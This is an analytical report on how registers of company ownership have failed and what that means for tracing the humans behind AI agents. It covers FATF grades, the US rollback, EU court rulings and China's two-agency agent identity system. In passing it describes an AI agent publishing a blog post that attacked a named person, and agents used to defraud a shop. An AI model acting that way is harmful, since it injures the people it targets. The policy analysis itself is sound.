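Police can usually force someone to hand over records only in their own country. Suppose the camera shop is in Germany and the fraudster set up the limited company in the US state of Delaware. To learn who is behind the company, the German police need American help. They will get the owner's name only if someone in the United States has recorded it and the authorities there are able and willing to share it.

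### Standards without law

FATF publishes 40 recommendations but can't make law. Countries write the recommendations into their own laws, partly because a bad evaluation can make business abroad harder for their banks. Recommendation 24 covers company ownership. Keatinge and Moiseienko's *For Whose Benefit?* explains that it originally required only that a country's "competent authorities" could get adequate, accurate and timely information. A country could keep a register, make companies hold the information themselves, or rely on the files of banks and other gatekeepers. Since 2022 the standard has required a register or an equally good alternative.

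Assessors evaluate each country about once every ten years and give it two sets of grades. The first rates the country's laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. The second rates results, from high to low, on 11 outcomes such as preventing the misuse of companies. Many countries score much better on laws than on results. In FATF's worldwide report of 2022, 52% of the jurisdictions assessed had adequate ownership laws, as FST Media reported, but only 9% were effective in practice. Those evaluations used the older, looser standard.

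A country can get good grades from FATF overall but a lower one on ownership. FATF rated Italy substantial, the second-highest grade, for eight outcomes but only moderate for corporate transparency, according to ACAMS's *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard*. Even a good ownership grade may be of little use to a foreigner who consults the register. In 2018, FATF rated Britain substantially effective on ownership although Companies House did not check what people filed, because the British authorities could also get information from banks and from companies themselves.

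FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" for increased monitoring, and the worst on a "black list". On 30 October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, leaving 18 countries, according to *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the black list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, told American banks to consider these lists when they review their procedures. Much of FATF's power comes from the decisions banks make in response to such lists.

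### The American register and its reversal

On 1 January 2021 the US Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which would keep a register closed to the public. FinCEN issued detailed rules in September 2022, and reporting began on 1 January 2024. The rules covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz. FATF raised the country's grade for Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

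Opponents challenged the Act in court, and judges in two cases blocked reporting nationwide. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* reports that the Supreme Court suspended one of these orders in January 2025 and a lower court suspended the other on 18 February. Reporting was then compulsory for less than two weeks before the Treasury announced on 2 March that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. Later that month, an interim rule exempted them.

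The final rule, which took effect on 14 August 2026, made the exemption permanent. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies are still covered, roughly one in 1,600 of the original total.

FinCEN also plans to delete the information that US companies and US persons have already filed. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the interim rule, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). It intends to delete the data all at once, using details such as a US passport or driving licence to identify US persons. It has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the records, and the public could comment until 30 November.

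The government's main reason is the burden on honest businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the rule would relieve "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security. FinCEN gave privacy and information security as reasons for the deletion. The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if collecting their information would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful against crime.

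NFIB, a small-business lobby group, welcomed the planned deletion in *Major Win for Main Street* (2025) and called the reporting rule "unconstitutional and invasive". But in December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Act was within Congress's powers and did not, on its face, violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

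Critics reply that the exemption removes the companies that matter most. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, says that American criminals regularly use American shell companies, and that former federal law enforcement officials and national security experts opposed the interim rule. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, cites the Treasury's own 2026 risk assessment, which describes shell companies that laundered the proceeds of drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. The auditors found that the Treasury had not identified a way to fill the gap and recommended that it identify one. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

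On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN has effectively rewritten the Act and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules.

The burden on small firms was real, and a database of millions of identity documents is an obvious target for thieves. But the claim that the information would not be highly useful against crime is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's account of shell companies. There is also little evidence of how useful the register would have been, because compulsory reporting lasted little more than a year, with interruptions. FATF's assessors found that nobody checked what companies filed, so a fraudster could have named the student.

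FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. Its assessors had visited in March, when the interim rule was in force.

| Year | Ownership rules on paper | Effectiveness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Largely compliant | No new grade |
| 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF wants the United States to end the exemption for US persons and to give federal authorities timely ownership information on domestic companies. The country has three years to complete FATF's main recommendations and must report on its progress, but it is not on the grey list. It scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes.

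### A request from the German police

To find out who owns the Delaware company, the German police could make a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which countries gather evidence for each other. It might go like this:

1. The police ask a German prosecutor to prepare the request, which has to describe the suspected fraud and explain why the ownership records matter.
2. The German authorities send it to the US Department of Justice, which checks it against the treaty and may send it back with questions.
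3. The Justice Department obtains the company's file from the Delaware registry. This gives the company's formation date and its registered agent, the local firm that accepts its legal post, but probably not its beneficial owner.
4. An American prosecutor asks a court to order the registered agent and the company's bank to produce their files.
5. The American authorities send whatever they obtain back to Germany.

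The request may fail at the fourth step. According to Pycraft, FATF found that American company service providers, lawyers and accountants remain outside comprehensive anti-money-laundering rules, so the registered agent may never have asked who owned the company. A bank should have asked, because a separate FinCEN rule still requires banks to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. If the company has no American bank account, the German police would have to start again in another country.

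The bank's file is also harder to check than it would have been with the FinCEN register. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use the register when they examined their customers. In February 2026 FinCEN also began letting banks limit their checks to a customer's first account, unless a bank has reason to doubt the earlier information or its own risk procedures call for another check.

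FATF grades international cooperation separately from ownership transparency. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated the country's cooperation substantial and its ownership transparency low, and in 2026 FATF again rated cooperation high or substantial. American officials could therefore respond promptly and helpfully to the German request without being able to name the owner.

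### Delays and faster routes

Evidence on how long such requests take, and how often countries refuse them, comes mostly from experts' judgements and individual cases. The World Bank's *The Global Hub for Beneficial Ownership Transparency* says that treaties provide ways to exchange ownership information, but none is consistently fast and effective. A taskforce reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, according to Mondo Visione, which reports that ownership systems remain "largely domestic in design" and make ownership chains across several countries hard to trace.

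The Singapore soldier whose company was used in the romance scam was arrested three years after the German victim complained. The border may explain only part of that delay.

Some countries do better. Members of a European body that applies FATF's standards have performed well on both international cooperation and ownership transparency, according to the body's annual report, which Wahl (2025) summarises in *MONEYVAL*. But this general verdict doesn't tell the German police how long a particular country will take to answer. Keatinge and Moiseienko suggested that FATF collect countries' reviews of their experience in getting ownership information from one another, which could reveal countries that have good laws but answer slowly.

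A country may also refuse a request. Treaties commonly allow this if the act is not a crime under local law or if granting the request would harm national interests. Officials with limited time may handle cases of terrorism or drug trafficking before a $40,000 fraud, and for the shop that delay could amount to a refusal.

The police can look for a quicker answer through a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity. The German FIU can ask its American counterpart, FinCEN, directly, without going to court, and may learn that a bank has already reported the company. But FinCEN can share only what it holds or can obtain, and the German police would normally need its permission to use the answer as evidence. They might therefore use the answer to decide which bank to name in a formal request.

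| Route | Who exchanges the information | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal legal request | Prosecutors, ministries and courts | Evidence for a trial | Slow, and can stall at several points |
| Exchange between FIUs | The two countries' FIUs | Leads | Usually needs permission for use in court |
| Tax exchange | Tax authorities | Tax cases | Restrictions on other uses |
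| Public register | Anyone | A quick first look | Shows only what the company filed |

None of these routes can supply information that nobody has collected. *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the OECD, which monitors the exchange of tax information, found the United States only partially compliant with its duty to make ownership information available. WealthBriefing's *OECD Scolds US On Beneficial Ownership; Ratings Cut Unlikely* quotes the OECD as finding "no enforcement of penalties or fines" against companies that failed to report their owners.

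### Did pressure on tax havens reduce secrecy or move it?

Pressure seems to have reduced secrecy in some tax havens, but anonymous companies remained easy to get elsewhere. The best evidence comes from experiments in which Findley and colleagues posed as customers of formation agents. Offers to set up a company without an identity check were much rarer in tax havens than in rich countries, but worldwide they were slightly more common in 2020 and 2021 than a decade earlier.

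These experiments show that a customer turned away in Jersey could have found a company to buy in the United States with little effort, so stricter rules in one place would do little to stop a determined fraudster. They can't prove that anyone did this, because they tested only what was on offer.

Some owners may react when a register opens. Luxembourg opened its ownership register in 2019. In 2020, according to Transparency International EU, more companies left the country's company register than joined it, for the first time in its history. Some owners may have moved their companies to a more secretive country, and others may have closed companies they no longer needed. The pandemic may also have contributed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the owners to their next company, in whatever country it was.

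Owners can also switch to another legal form without leaving the country. Keatinge and Moiseienko warn that governments allow this when they apply different rules to companies, trusts and partnerships.

The new American rule creates a similar opening for foreigners. A foreign company that registers to do business in the United States has to report its foreign owners, but a company formed in the United States doesn't, even if all its owners are foreign. A foreign fraudster can therefore set up in the United States without reporting to FinCEN by forming a company in Delaware.

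FATF's lists put little pressure on the United States to close this gap. The British Virgin Islands are on the grey list. The United States is not, despite having the lowest possible grade for ownership transparency, because FATF judges the whole system and the American one is strong in most other respects. The lists therefore give banks more reason to be wary of a company from the British Virgin Islands than of one from Delaware.

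### One agent in four countries

An agent can spread a trace over several countries at almost no cost to its operator. Suppose the camera shop is in Germany, the server that sent the emails is in Singapore, the model vendor is in the United States, and the operator lives and banks in a fourth country. At first, the German police know only about the server. The hosting company in Singapore can tell them which vendor the server contacted, the vendor can tell them which card paid for the account, and the card's issuer can tell them who holds it.

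The police need the answer to each request before they know where to send the next, so the delays add up. If every request takes six months, the police learn the vendor's name after six months, the bank's after a year and the cardholder's after 18 months. By the end of the first six months, the vendor may already have deleted its log. The police could ask the vendor to preserve its records while the formal request went through, but only once they knew which vendor it was.

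A search for a planted signal could save the first six months, because the police could send the signal to every vendor at once. But Chocron and colleagues would let only registered authorities request such a search, so American vendors would have to decide whether to accept the German police as one. If they accepted only American authorities, the Germans would need a formal request just to start the search.

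The operator can also choose the countries. If Singapore, the United States and the fourth country each give a useful answer 80% of the time, independently of one another, the trace succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. If the operator picks a fourth country that gives a useful answer only 10% of the time, the figure falls to 6%, and it could not rise above 10% even if the other two always answered.

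An operator can run an open-weight model on a rented computer in a country with no agent scheme. Other countries can't make the hosting company keep records or check its customers, but they can require their own businesses to refuse agents that lack an acceptable credential.

Governments might also copy FATF and list countries whose agents deserve extra checks. Such a list would work better if it covered the countries that issue agent credentials, rather than the places agents appear to come from. A company's papers show where it was registered, but an agent's network address shows only the last computer its messages passed through. An operator anywhere can make an agent appear to come from Germany by renting a server there.

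### Recognising foreign credentials

The shop's software can check the signature on a foreign credential as easily as on a German one. To rely on the credential, the shop also needs to know that the issuer identified the operator properly and that someone will reveal the operator's name if the agent commits fraud. Both depend on the law in the issuer's country, which can change after other countries have decided to trust it. A German official who relied on FATF's upgrade of the United States in 2024 would have had to reconsider within about a year, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies. FATF did not issue its next grade until December 2026.

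A foreign government could also order an issuer to erase its records while the credentials still worked. The shop would keep seeing valid signatures, but nobody could connect them to a person.

In China's system, only a legal authority can learn who is behind an agent. A foreign shop could confirm that someone had verified the operator, but police in the shop's country would need Chinese help to get the name. This kind of arrangement "does not travel across jurisdictions", as He and colleagues acknowledge. They contrast it with the European Union's digital identity wallet, whose users decide what to disclose. A wallet could give the shop a name before it shipped anything, without a foreign court, but a user could also choose to disclose nothing.

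He and colleagues predict that the agent economy will split between countries that have the rule of law and countries that don't. They imagine one country whose courts effectively restrain the government and another whose courts do not. The first can justify a system that hides operators' names from everyone except its legal authorities. It must not reveal a name at the second country's request unless the request meets the first country's standards of due process. As a result, they argue, the market for agents splits along the border.

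The prediction about tracing is convincing. Countries already refuse requests from governments whose courts they distrust, and a government that is repeatedly refused has less reason to answer requests itself. A fraud victim in either country would then find it hard to get a name.

It is less clear that trade would split too. Companies already do business in countries whose courts they don't trust, and protect themselves by asking for payment in advance or using a bank or platform that guarantees the deal. The camera shop could have avoided its loss by waiting for the money to arrive, wherever the agent came from. A platform that both sides trust could also vouch for a foreign agent and promise to cover any losses. A split seems more likely where advance payment offers little protection, for example when an agent requests credit or access to a hospital's records.

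He and colleagues call their prediction falsifiable, but they don't say how much separation would confirm it. It could be tested by checking whether online services accept agent credentials less often when the issuing country has no working legal assistance treaty with the service's country. Under present law, linking an agent to a person in the Chinese system is voluntary, so unlinked agents can still deal with any foreign service that accepts them.

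## Who should be allowed to learn who is behind an agent?

A scheme that reliably identified operators would still need a rule about who may see their names. The camera shop wants to know who took its lenses. But a rival would also like to know which purchasing agents a retailer runs, and a stalker might want to know which agent books his former partner's appointments. Governments have tried publishing the names of company owners, releasing them only to people who show a legitimate interest, and keeping them for the authorities.

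| Who is affected | Names open to everyone | Names open to those with a legitimate interest | Names for authorities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud victims | Can look up the name at once | Must apply and explain why they need it | Must persuade the police or a court to act |
| Journalists | Can search every entry for patterns | Can ask about an entry if officials accept their reason | Depend on leaks and official announcements |
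| Business rivals | Can see which agents a competitor runs | Get nothing unless they give a false reason | Get nothing |
| People at risk | Anyone can find them unless they have an exemption | Officials screen applicants and may grant an exemption | Private individuals can't find them, but the state can |

Publication would usually reveal more about an agent's operator than about a company's owner. If anyone could look up the person behind an agent, every website the agent visited could identify that person. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal far less than these instructions. No company involved needs to know all of this, but companies that recognised the same identifier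 could work it out by combining their information.

### The EU Court of Justice on owners' names

The European Union has tried both of the more open rules. In 2015 it allowed access for people with a legitimate interest, and in 2018 it opened the ownership registers to everyone. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down general public access in a case about Luxembourg's register. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may interfere with the rights to private life and protection of personal data only as far as is strictly necessary. Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that the 2018 rule failed this test because it gave a potentially unlimited number of people unrestricted access.

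The Court considered the narrower rule on 21 May 2026. In an Italian trust mandate, a trust company manages, in its own name, assets that a client still owns, so outsiders see only the trust company. Italy required trust companies to report the people behind these mandates. Anyone with a legitimate interest could then apply to the local chamber of commerce for the names. Several trust companies challenged the requirement.

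The Court agreed that disclosure interferes with the clients' rights but found the interference justified. According to Kanstinger, the judges reasoned that outsiders add oversight beyond that of authorities and gatekeepers. They also found that the rule went no further than necessary, because applicants must show an interest in combating money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes behind them.

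People at risk can ask the chamber of commerce to withhold their names. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Anti-money laundering* (2026), lists dangers such as kidnapping, blackmail and harassment, and the exemption can also cover children. Under Italian law, if a chamber refused an exemption, a court could not block access to the name while it reviewed the refusal. The trust companies won on this point, and the Court of Justice held that courts must have that power. Otherwise, someone could win their case after the person they feared had already obtained their name.

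The Italian test would probably suit the camera shop, since fraudsters often launder what they take. It would suit Scott Shambaugh less well, because the agent's blog post attacking him harmed his reputation but involved no money laundering. A legitimate-interest rule for agents would have to cover more kinds of harm than one written for money laundering.

On 3 September 2026 the Court extended its objection to lists of shareholders. Seventeen minority shareholders of a Latvian public company had complained about a law that put their details online, where anyone could download them in bulk without identifying themselves. According to IDPC's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026), a summary by Malta's data protection regulator, Latvia published each person's name, personal identification number, identity document number, contact address, email address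 and shareholding.

Latvia's constitutional court identified three purposes for the law: a transparent business environment, the prevention of money laundering, and the enforcement of sanctions. The Court of Justice held that even these purposes don't justify putting shareholders' personal data online without any condition on access. Latvia published an unusually intrusive set of details, but the Court objected to the lack of conditions, so publishing names alone might fail too.

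An EU register that let anyone look up the human behind an agent would probably fail for the same reason, and it would reveal more than a shareholding does. But the Charter rights at issue mainly protect individuals, so a register could perhaps publish the names of companies that operate agents and restrict access to the names of individuals. In the lens fraud, the shop could then look up the limited company immediately but would have to apply to find out who owned it.

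Another case, C-609/26, is about exemptions. MLex's *Limits on access to beneficial ownership data face EU top court review* (2026) reports that the Court must clarify when owners on Luxembourg's register may restrict access because of "exceptional circumstances" and "disproportionate risk". The questions include whether each owner must show a risk to them individually and whether national security can justify an exemption.

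Exempting whole categories of agent operators from disclosure could help operators who share a danger. A women's shelter might find it easier to show that shelters in general face threats than to prove a threat against one member of staff. But fraudsters could falsely claim to belong to an exempt category.

### Why campaigners object to access on request

Knobel argues that a legitimate-interest rule mostly keeps people from getting access, although it looks balanced in theory. He says the EU abandoned the rule in 2018 because it hadn't worked. He adds that Transparency International reported in 2025 that it was still not working properly in most EU countries.

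His most striking example comes from Argentina, where anyone could once see who held shares in a company. When a former vice president came under investigation for corruption, the commercial registry began to allow access only to people with a legitimate interest. It then decided that journalists and legislators who were investigating the vice president had no such interest, and they had to go to court. This is a single case and can't show how often this happens, but officials who judge other people's reasons for wanting access can end up shielding a politician.

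Even a fair procedure would rule out some useful research. Global Witness found a director of 761 companies at one address in Leeds because it could download the whole British register. Someone who must request information about one company at a time can't find a pattern among companies that nobody suspects yet. A register could give trusted researchers access to all its data, but somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust.

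The Latvian court also raised the practical problem that the registry might be unable to check whether each applicant really had a legitimate interest. In a passage Knobel quotes, the Court of Justice replied that such difficulties don't make unrestricted publication strictly necessary. That follows from the Court's legal test, but registers would still need staff to check applicants. If an agent register received 200,000 requests a year and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs. Applicants could use agents to write their requests, so the number might grow quickly.

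Knobel also objects that the Court required no evidence of harm. Shareholder lists have been online for decades in countries such as New Zealand and Ecuador, and he says there is no evidence that anyone has misused them. This is a reasonable reply to the Latvian shareholders, who predicted misuse. However, a criminal who finds a victim in a downloaded list may leave no link between the crime and the list, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

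He also finds an inconsistency in the September judgment. EU law still requires a public company's founding documents to name its initial shareholders, but nothing requires the company to publish later changes. Someone who founds a company therefore has less privacy than someone who buys it from the founder a week later. An agent register would have the same inconsistency if it published who first registered an agent but hid the person who later bought it and used it for fraud.

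Knobel also responds to the Court's requirement that governments choose the least intrusive measure that works. He says that shareholders who want privacy can already hold their shares through another company. That is true, but the argument could backfire, because this is the same layering that makes beneficial owners hard to find.

### How China's system separates names from agents

China's national agent identity system is designed for access by authorities only. Its builders include employees of the state bodies that run it and the head of a company that co-developed it, so their description is an insider's account. Three bodies take part:

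- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who each person is but doesn't know which agents they have.
- The State Information Center, which belongs to the country's economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person but doesn't know the person's name.
- The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain, gives agents their addresses and holds no information about who is behind them.

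The ministry already ran an identity service for people. 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the ministry's rules for that service, took effect on 15 July 2025. They provide for a "network number" made of letters and digits, which stands for a person but doesn't contain their identity details. The agent system builds on this idea. Suppose the camera shop and the fraudster are both in China, and the shop accepts orders only from agents with a valid credential:

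1. The fraudster opens the State Information Center's app, which sends him to the ministry's service. The service checks his identity and his face.
2. The ministry gives the Center a reference number for him, without his name. The number stays the same whenever he deals with the Center, but any other organisation that uses the service would receive a different one.
3. He installs the Center's software on his own computer and links his agent to his record. The agent has its own key pair, and the Center signs a credential for its public key. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
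4. When the agent places the order, the software produces a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The shop checks the proof and keeps a copy. It doesn't see his name or his reference number.
5. The shop reports the fraud to the police and hands over the record. A legal authority orders the Center to reveal the reference number for that agent.
6. The same authority then orders the ministry to say whose number it is.

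Only the legal authority ever holds both the owners' names and the records of which agents belong to the same owner. A hacker who stole the Center's database would learn which agents share an owner but not who the owner is, and one who broke into the ministry would find names but not the agents linked to them. The shop's records contain no names to steal or sell. A single database with strict access rules would offer none of these protections once someone got inside.

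For companies, the first step uses the market regulator's records instead of the police check. The builders say little about this route because company details are mostly public. But tracing an agent this way would identify only the company, not whoever controls it.

The system can trace only what passes through it. If the shop had accepted an ordinary email without a proof, it could not connect the order to an entry, and the police would have to start from the usual evidence.

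### The limits that the builders concede

The most serious weakness the builders acknowledge in their design is that both agencies belong to one state. A government that can compel the ministry can also compel the Center, so separating them slows tracing and leaves two sets of paperwork but can't prevent tracing. The builders call the separation a barrier of governance rather than technology.

No software enforces the legal safeguard either. Each agency is supposed to demand a valid legal order before it answers, but when an official who is authorised to make requests makes an improper one, the agency's own officials have to be willing to refuse it.

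The person traced is not told, so they can hardly complain about an improper trace. Neither agency could tell them, because the Center knows only that it handed over a number, and the ministry knows only that it matched a number to a name. The legal authority could tell them but doesn't have to.

Outside inspectors would also find it hard to detect abuse. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody may combine the two logs, because whoever did so would learn which agents belonged to whom. The builders suggest that the system still needs regular publication of the total number of traces and an independent body with the power to compare the logs. Totals wouldn't reveal whether any one trace was proper, but they would show a large increase, such as from 40 a month to 40,000.

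The main drawback for victims is that they can't look up an operator themselves. The builders chose this because a company that wanted to identify its users could use any route open to the camera shop. They accept that a victim can seek redress only by triggering an official trace.

This conflicts with another of their aims, which is to keep a power meant for serious crimes from spreading to minor offences, civil disputes and routine surveillance. The shop's $40,000 claim could itself be a civil dispute if the police decline to treat it as a crime. If the authorities trace agents only for serious crimes, many victims will never learn who was behind the agent, but tracing agents for every unpaid invoice will routinely show officials what ordinary people use them for.

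Businesses can still learn a lot without the name. An agent keeps the same address everywhere, so services that pool their records can follow it across them. Its behaviour may then identify its operator even if its credential doesn't, for example when it books doctor and school appointments for a single household. The builders acknowledge this and note that no identity system could prevent it.

Some honest people may not be able to get a credential. Face recognition works less well for some groups than for others, and anyone the ministry's check wrongly rejects can't link an agent. Linking is voluntary for now, but people who can't do it would be at a serious disadvantage if most services began to require it.

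Where courts don't credibly restrain those who do the tracing, the system's builders advise, "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China's courts provide that restraint, explaining that a legal analysis is beyond their expertise. The case for using their system in China depends on the answer, though they may simply be honest about the limits of what engineers know.

### Did the system launch?

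The builders planned a public launch between July and September 2026. It is unclear whether that happened, partly because Chinese organisations announced several agent identity schemes at about the same time:

- In July, more than 2,000 agents in key industries received identity codes under a new set of national standards, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report from a Chinese business news outlet.
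- On 18 September, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, began a trial of its own agent identity network in the city of Xiamen. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), from the local newspaper, says that Beijing already had a trial and that six applications joined the Xiamen network. By 9 October the academy was inviting companies and developers to apply, as 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports.
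- In October, CNNIC and the cloud company Alibaba Cloud presented a platform that verifies agents through domain names and digital certificates. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes its registration log as tamper-proof.

None of these announcements mentions the police ministry's identity service or the State Information Center. The October platform appears to be separate from the two-agency system, although CNNIC takes part in the platform and also issues addresses in that system.

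A closer match is the platform for registering and looking up agent identities that organisers released on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026), a report in the state science newspaper 科技日报, doesn't name the platform's operator. The platform may be the public version of the two-agency system, in which case it came at least a month late, or it may be a separate scheme.

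There are no public figures for how many agents people have linked through the two agencies or how often an authority has traced one. The 2,000 identity codes can't be used instead, because the announcement doesn't connect them to this system. The builders have promised to publish these figures when the government allows it, in some cases only as ranges. They have also promised not to present a low number of traces as a success. A low number could mean that the system deters fraud or that hardly anyone uses it.

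### Credentials that users hold themselves

With a credential like the European Union's digital identity wallet, operators would choose what to show. A camera shop could require a verified name before shipping lenses an agent had ordered, and if the order turned out to be fraudulent, the shop could give the name to its lawyer right away.

Of the designs discussed here, the wallet could help victims fastest, provided they ask who is behind the agent before the harm occurs. Shambaugh never agreed to deal with the agent that attacked him, so he had no chance to ask. An operator can also look for a shop that checks less carefully. The wallet has no built-in way for a court to obtain the operator's name afterwards.

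Wallets would suit agents less well than people. A person can decide a few times a day what to reveal, but an agent may make thousands of requests, so its operator would probably set a general rule rather than approve each one. If shops commonly demanded names, the easiest rule would be to reveal one whenever asked. Many companies would then hold the information that the Chinese design keeps from them.

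The builders of the Chinese system also point to a weakness in the European wallet. EU law forbids the issuer of a credential from tracking where people use it unless they give permission. But in the current formats, the issuer's signature on a credential looks the same each time its holder presents it. If a shop passed that signature back to the issuer, the issuer could recognise the customer. The builders are comparing a rival design with their own, but their objection is sound as long as the signature doesn't change.

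### Splitting the power to trace

Cryptography can prevent any one body from revealing an operator's name alone. The name is encrypted, and *n* bodies each hold a share of the key. Any *k* of them can decrypt the name together, but fewer than *k* learn nothing.

A straight line illustrates the case *k* = 2. Suppose the secret is 7, and someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One body receives the point (1, 10), another receives (2, 13) and a third receives (3, 16). Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so no body can work out the secret alone. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret, 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the secret.

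The number of bodies affects both abuse and reliability. Suppose each body, independently of the others, would go along with 10% of improper trace requests and answer 90% of proper ones.

| Bodies that must cooperate | Improper traces that succeed | Proper traces that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

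China's system resembles the second row, since both agencies must answer. A scheme that let any three of five bodies open a record would resist abuse about equally well. It would also fail far fewer victims, because it could still work with two bodies unavailable.

The builders concede that such a scheme would resist abuse better than theirs. They didn't use one because they would have had to re-engineer the ministry's existing identity service, which they were building on. They also mention the work of issuing, replacing and recovering keys across several institutions.

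Their strongest objection is that the state would probably appoint all the bodies, and the figures in the table would then be far too optimistic. If there is a 5% chance that the government can make every body cooperate at once, improper traces will succeed at least 5% of the time, even if all five must agree. Adding more government departments wouldn't lower that risk. A body that holds a share of this power would have to be able to refuse the government and survive, as an independent court or a foreign institution might.

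The builders suggest choosing among these designs according to whom operators have most reason to fear. They favour letting only the authorities see names if the main threat is companies, and credentials that users hold themselves if it is the state. But operators in the same country may fear different parties. A retailer may worry mainly about rivals learning what it is buying, while a journalist who uses an agent to search public contracts may worry mainly about the government.

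## What would an agent identity scheme need to avoid the same failures?

The table lists nine requirements for an agent identity scheme, each suggested by a failure of ownership registers or customer checks. An issuer here is the firm or public body that checks an operator and signs its agents' credentials. The last column shows which requirements rest on evidence about companies and which are inference. The evidence mostly shows that the failures are real, and there is much less evidence on whether the remedies work.

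| Failure | Requirement | Who carries it out | What remains unsolved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can't prove which agent acted | Agents sign high-stakes actions | Operators sign, and shops keep the record | Harm that involves no request, such as hacking | Inference |
| Nominees with genuine papers pass identity checks | Issuers check control as well as identity | Issuers | Well-coached straw principals | Companies |
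| Entries go out of date | Credentials expire, and operators prove control again | Issuers and operators | Secret sales between checks | Companies for the failure, inference for the remedy |
| One person fronts for hundreds of companies | Nominees declare who instructs them, and issuers examine parties with unusually many agents | Nominees and issuers | Nominees who front for a single operator | Companies |
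| The trail breaks when agents delegate | Each party records every delegation | Operators, application companies and tool providers | Lost or false records | Inference |
| The trace ends at nobody, or at someone who can't pay | A fallback party answers to the victim | Issuers or insurers | The real operator may go free | Inference |
| People gain nothing by registering | Services refuse agents without credentials where stakes are high | Shops, payment firms and hosts | False entries that nobody detects | Companies |
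| Requests for records stall | Lawful trace requests have a deadline | Issuers, vendors and hosts | Countries outside the scheme | Telephone carriers |
| Gatekeepers skip checks | Regulators test them undercover | Regulators | Whether testing changes behaviour | Companies for the failure, inference for the remedy |

### Signatures and delegation records

If agents signed everything they did, the records would reveal a great deal about honest operators. He et al. use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a record tied to an agent's identity. A scheme can keep no records at all, or one per session, per call or per message. More detailed records make it easier to attribute harm, but also to track an agent.

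A sensible compromise is to require signatures only when an agent commits someone to pay, moves money, opens personal records or changes someone else's computer system. In the lens fraud, the agent would have to sign the order, including the price, delivery address and payment terms, but could browse the shop's website without signing.

A signature doesn't always identify one agent, because sub-agents may share their parent's key, as they can in the Chinese system. This may not matter if the shop only wants to find the operator, but it matters a lot if the operator says that no human asked for a forged bank confirmation.

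A delegation record would help to settle that. Each party would record who gave it the task, when, and with what permissions, and would add a digital fingerprint of the previous record so that later changes could be detected. The parties could keep these records themselves and produce them only after an incident, so no central database of everyone's tasks would be needed. To discourage gaps, the law could hold a party responsible if it can't show who it was acting for. A reseller that kept no records would then be responsible for fraud committed by a customer it couldn't identify.

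### Checking control

An issuer first needs a definition of control that operators can't easily get around. Open Ownership's *Guide to drafting effective legislation for beneficial ownership transparency* recommends a broad definition based on who controls a company in practice, with examples and a catch-all clause. For agents, the law could cover any human who can decide what the agent does, change its instructions or collect what it earns. This would include the fraudster who directs the student's agent, even though his name isn't on any of the paperwork.

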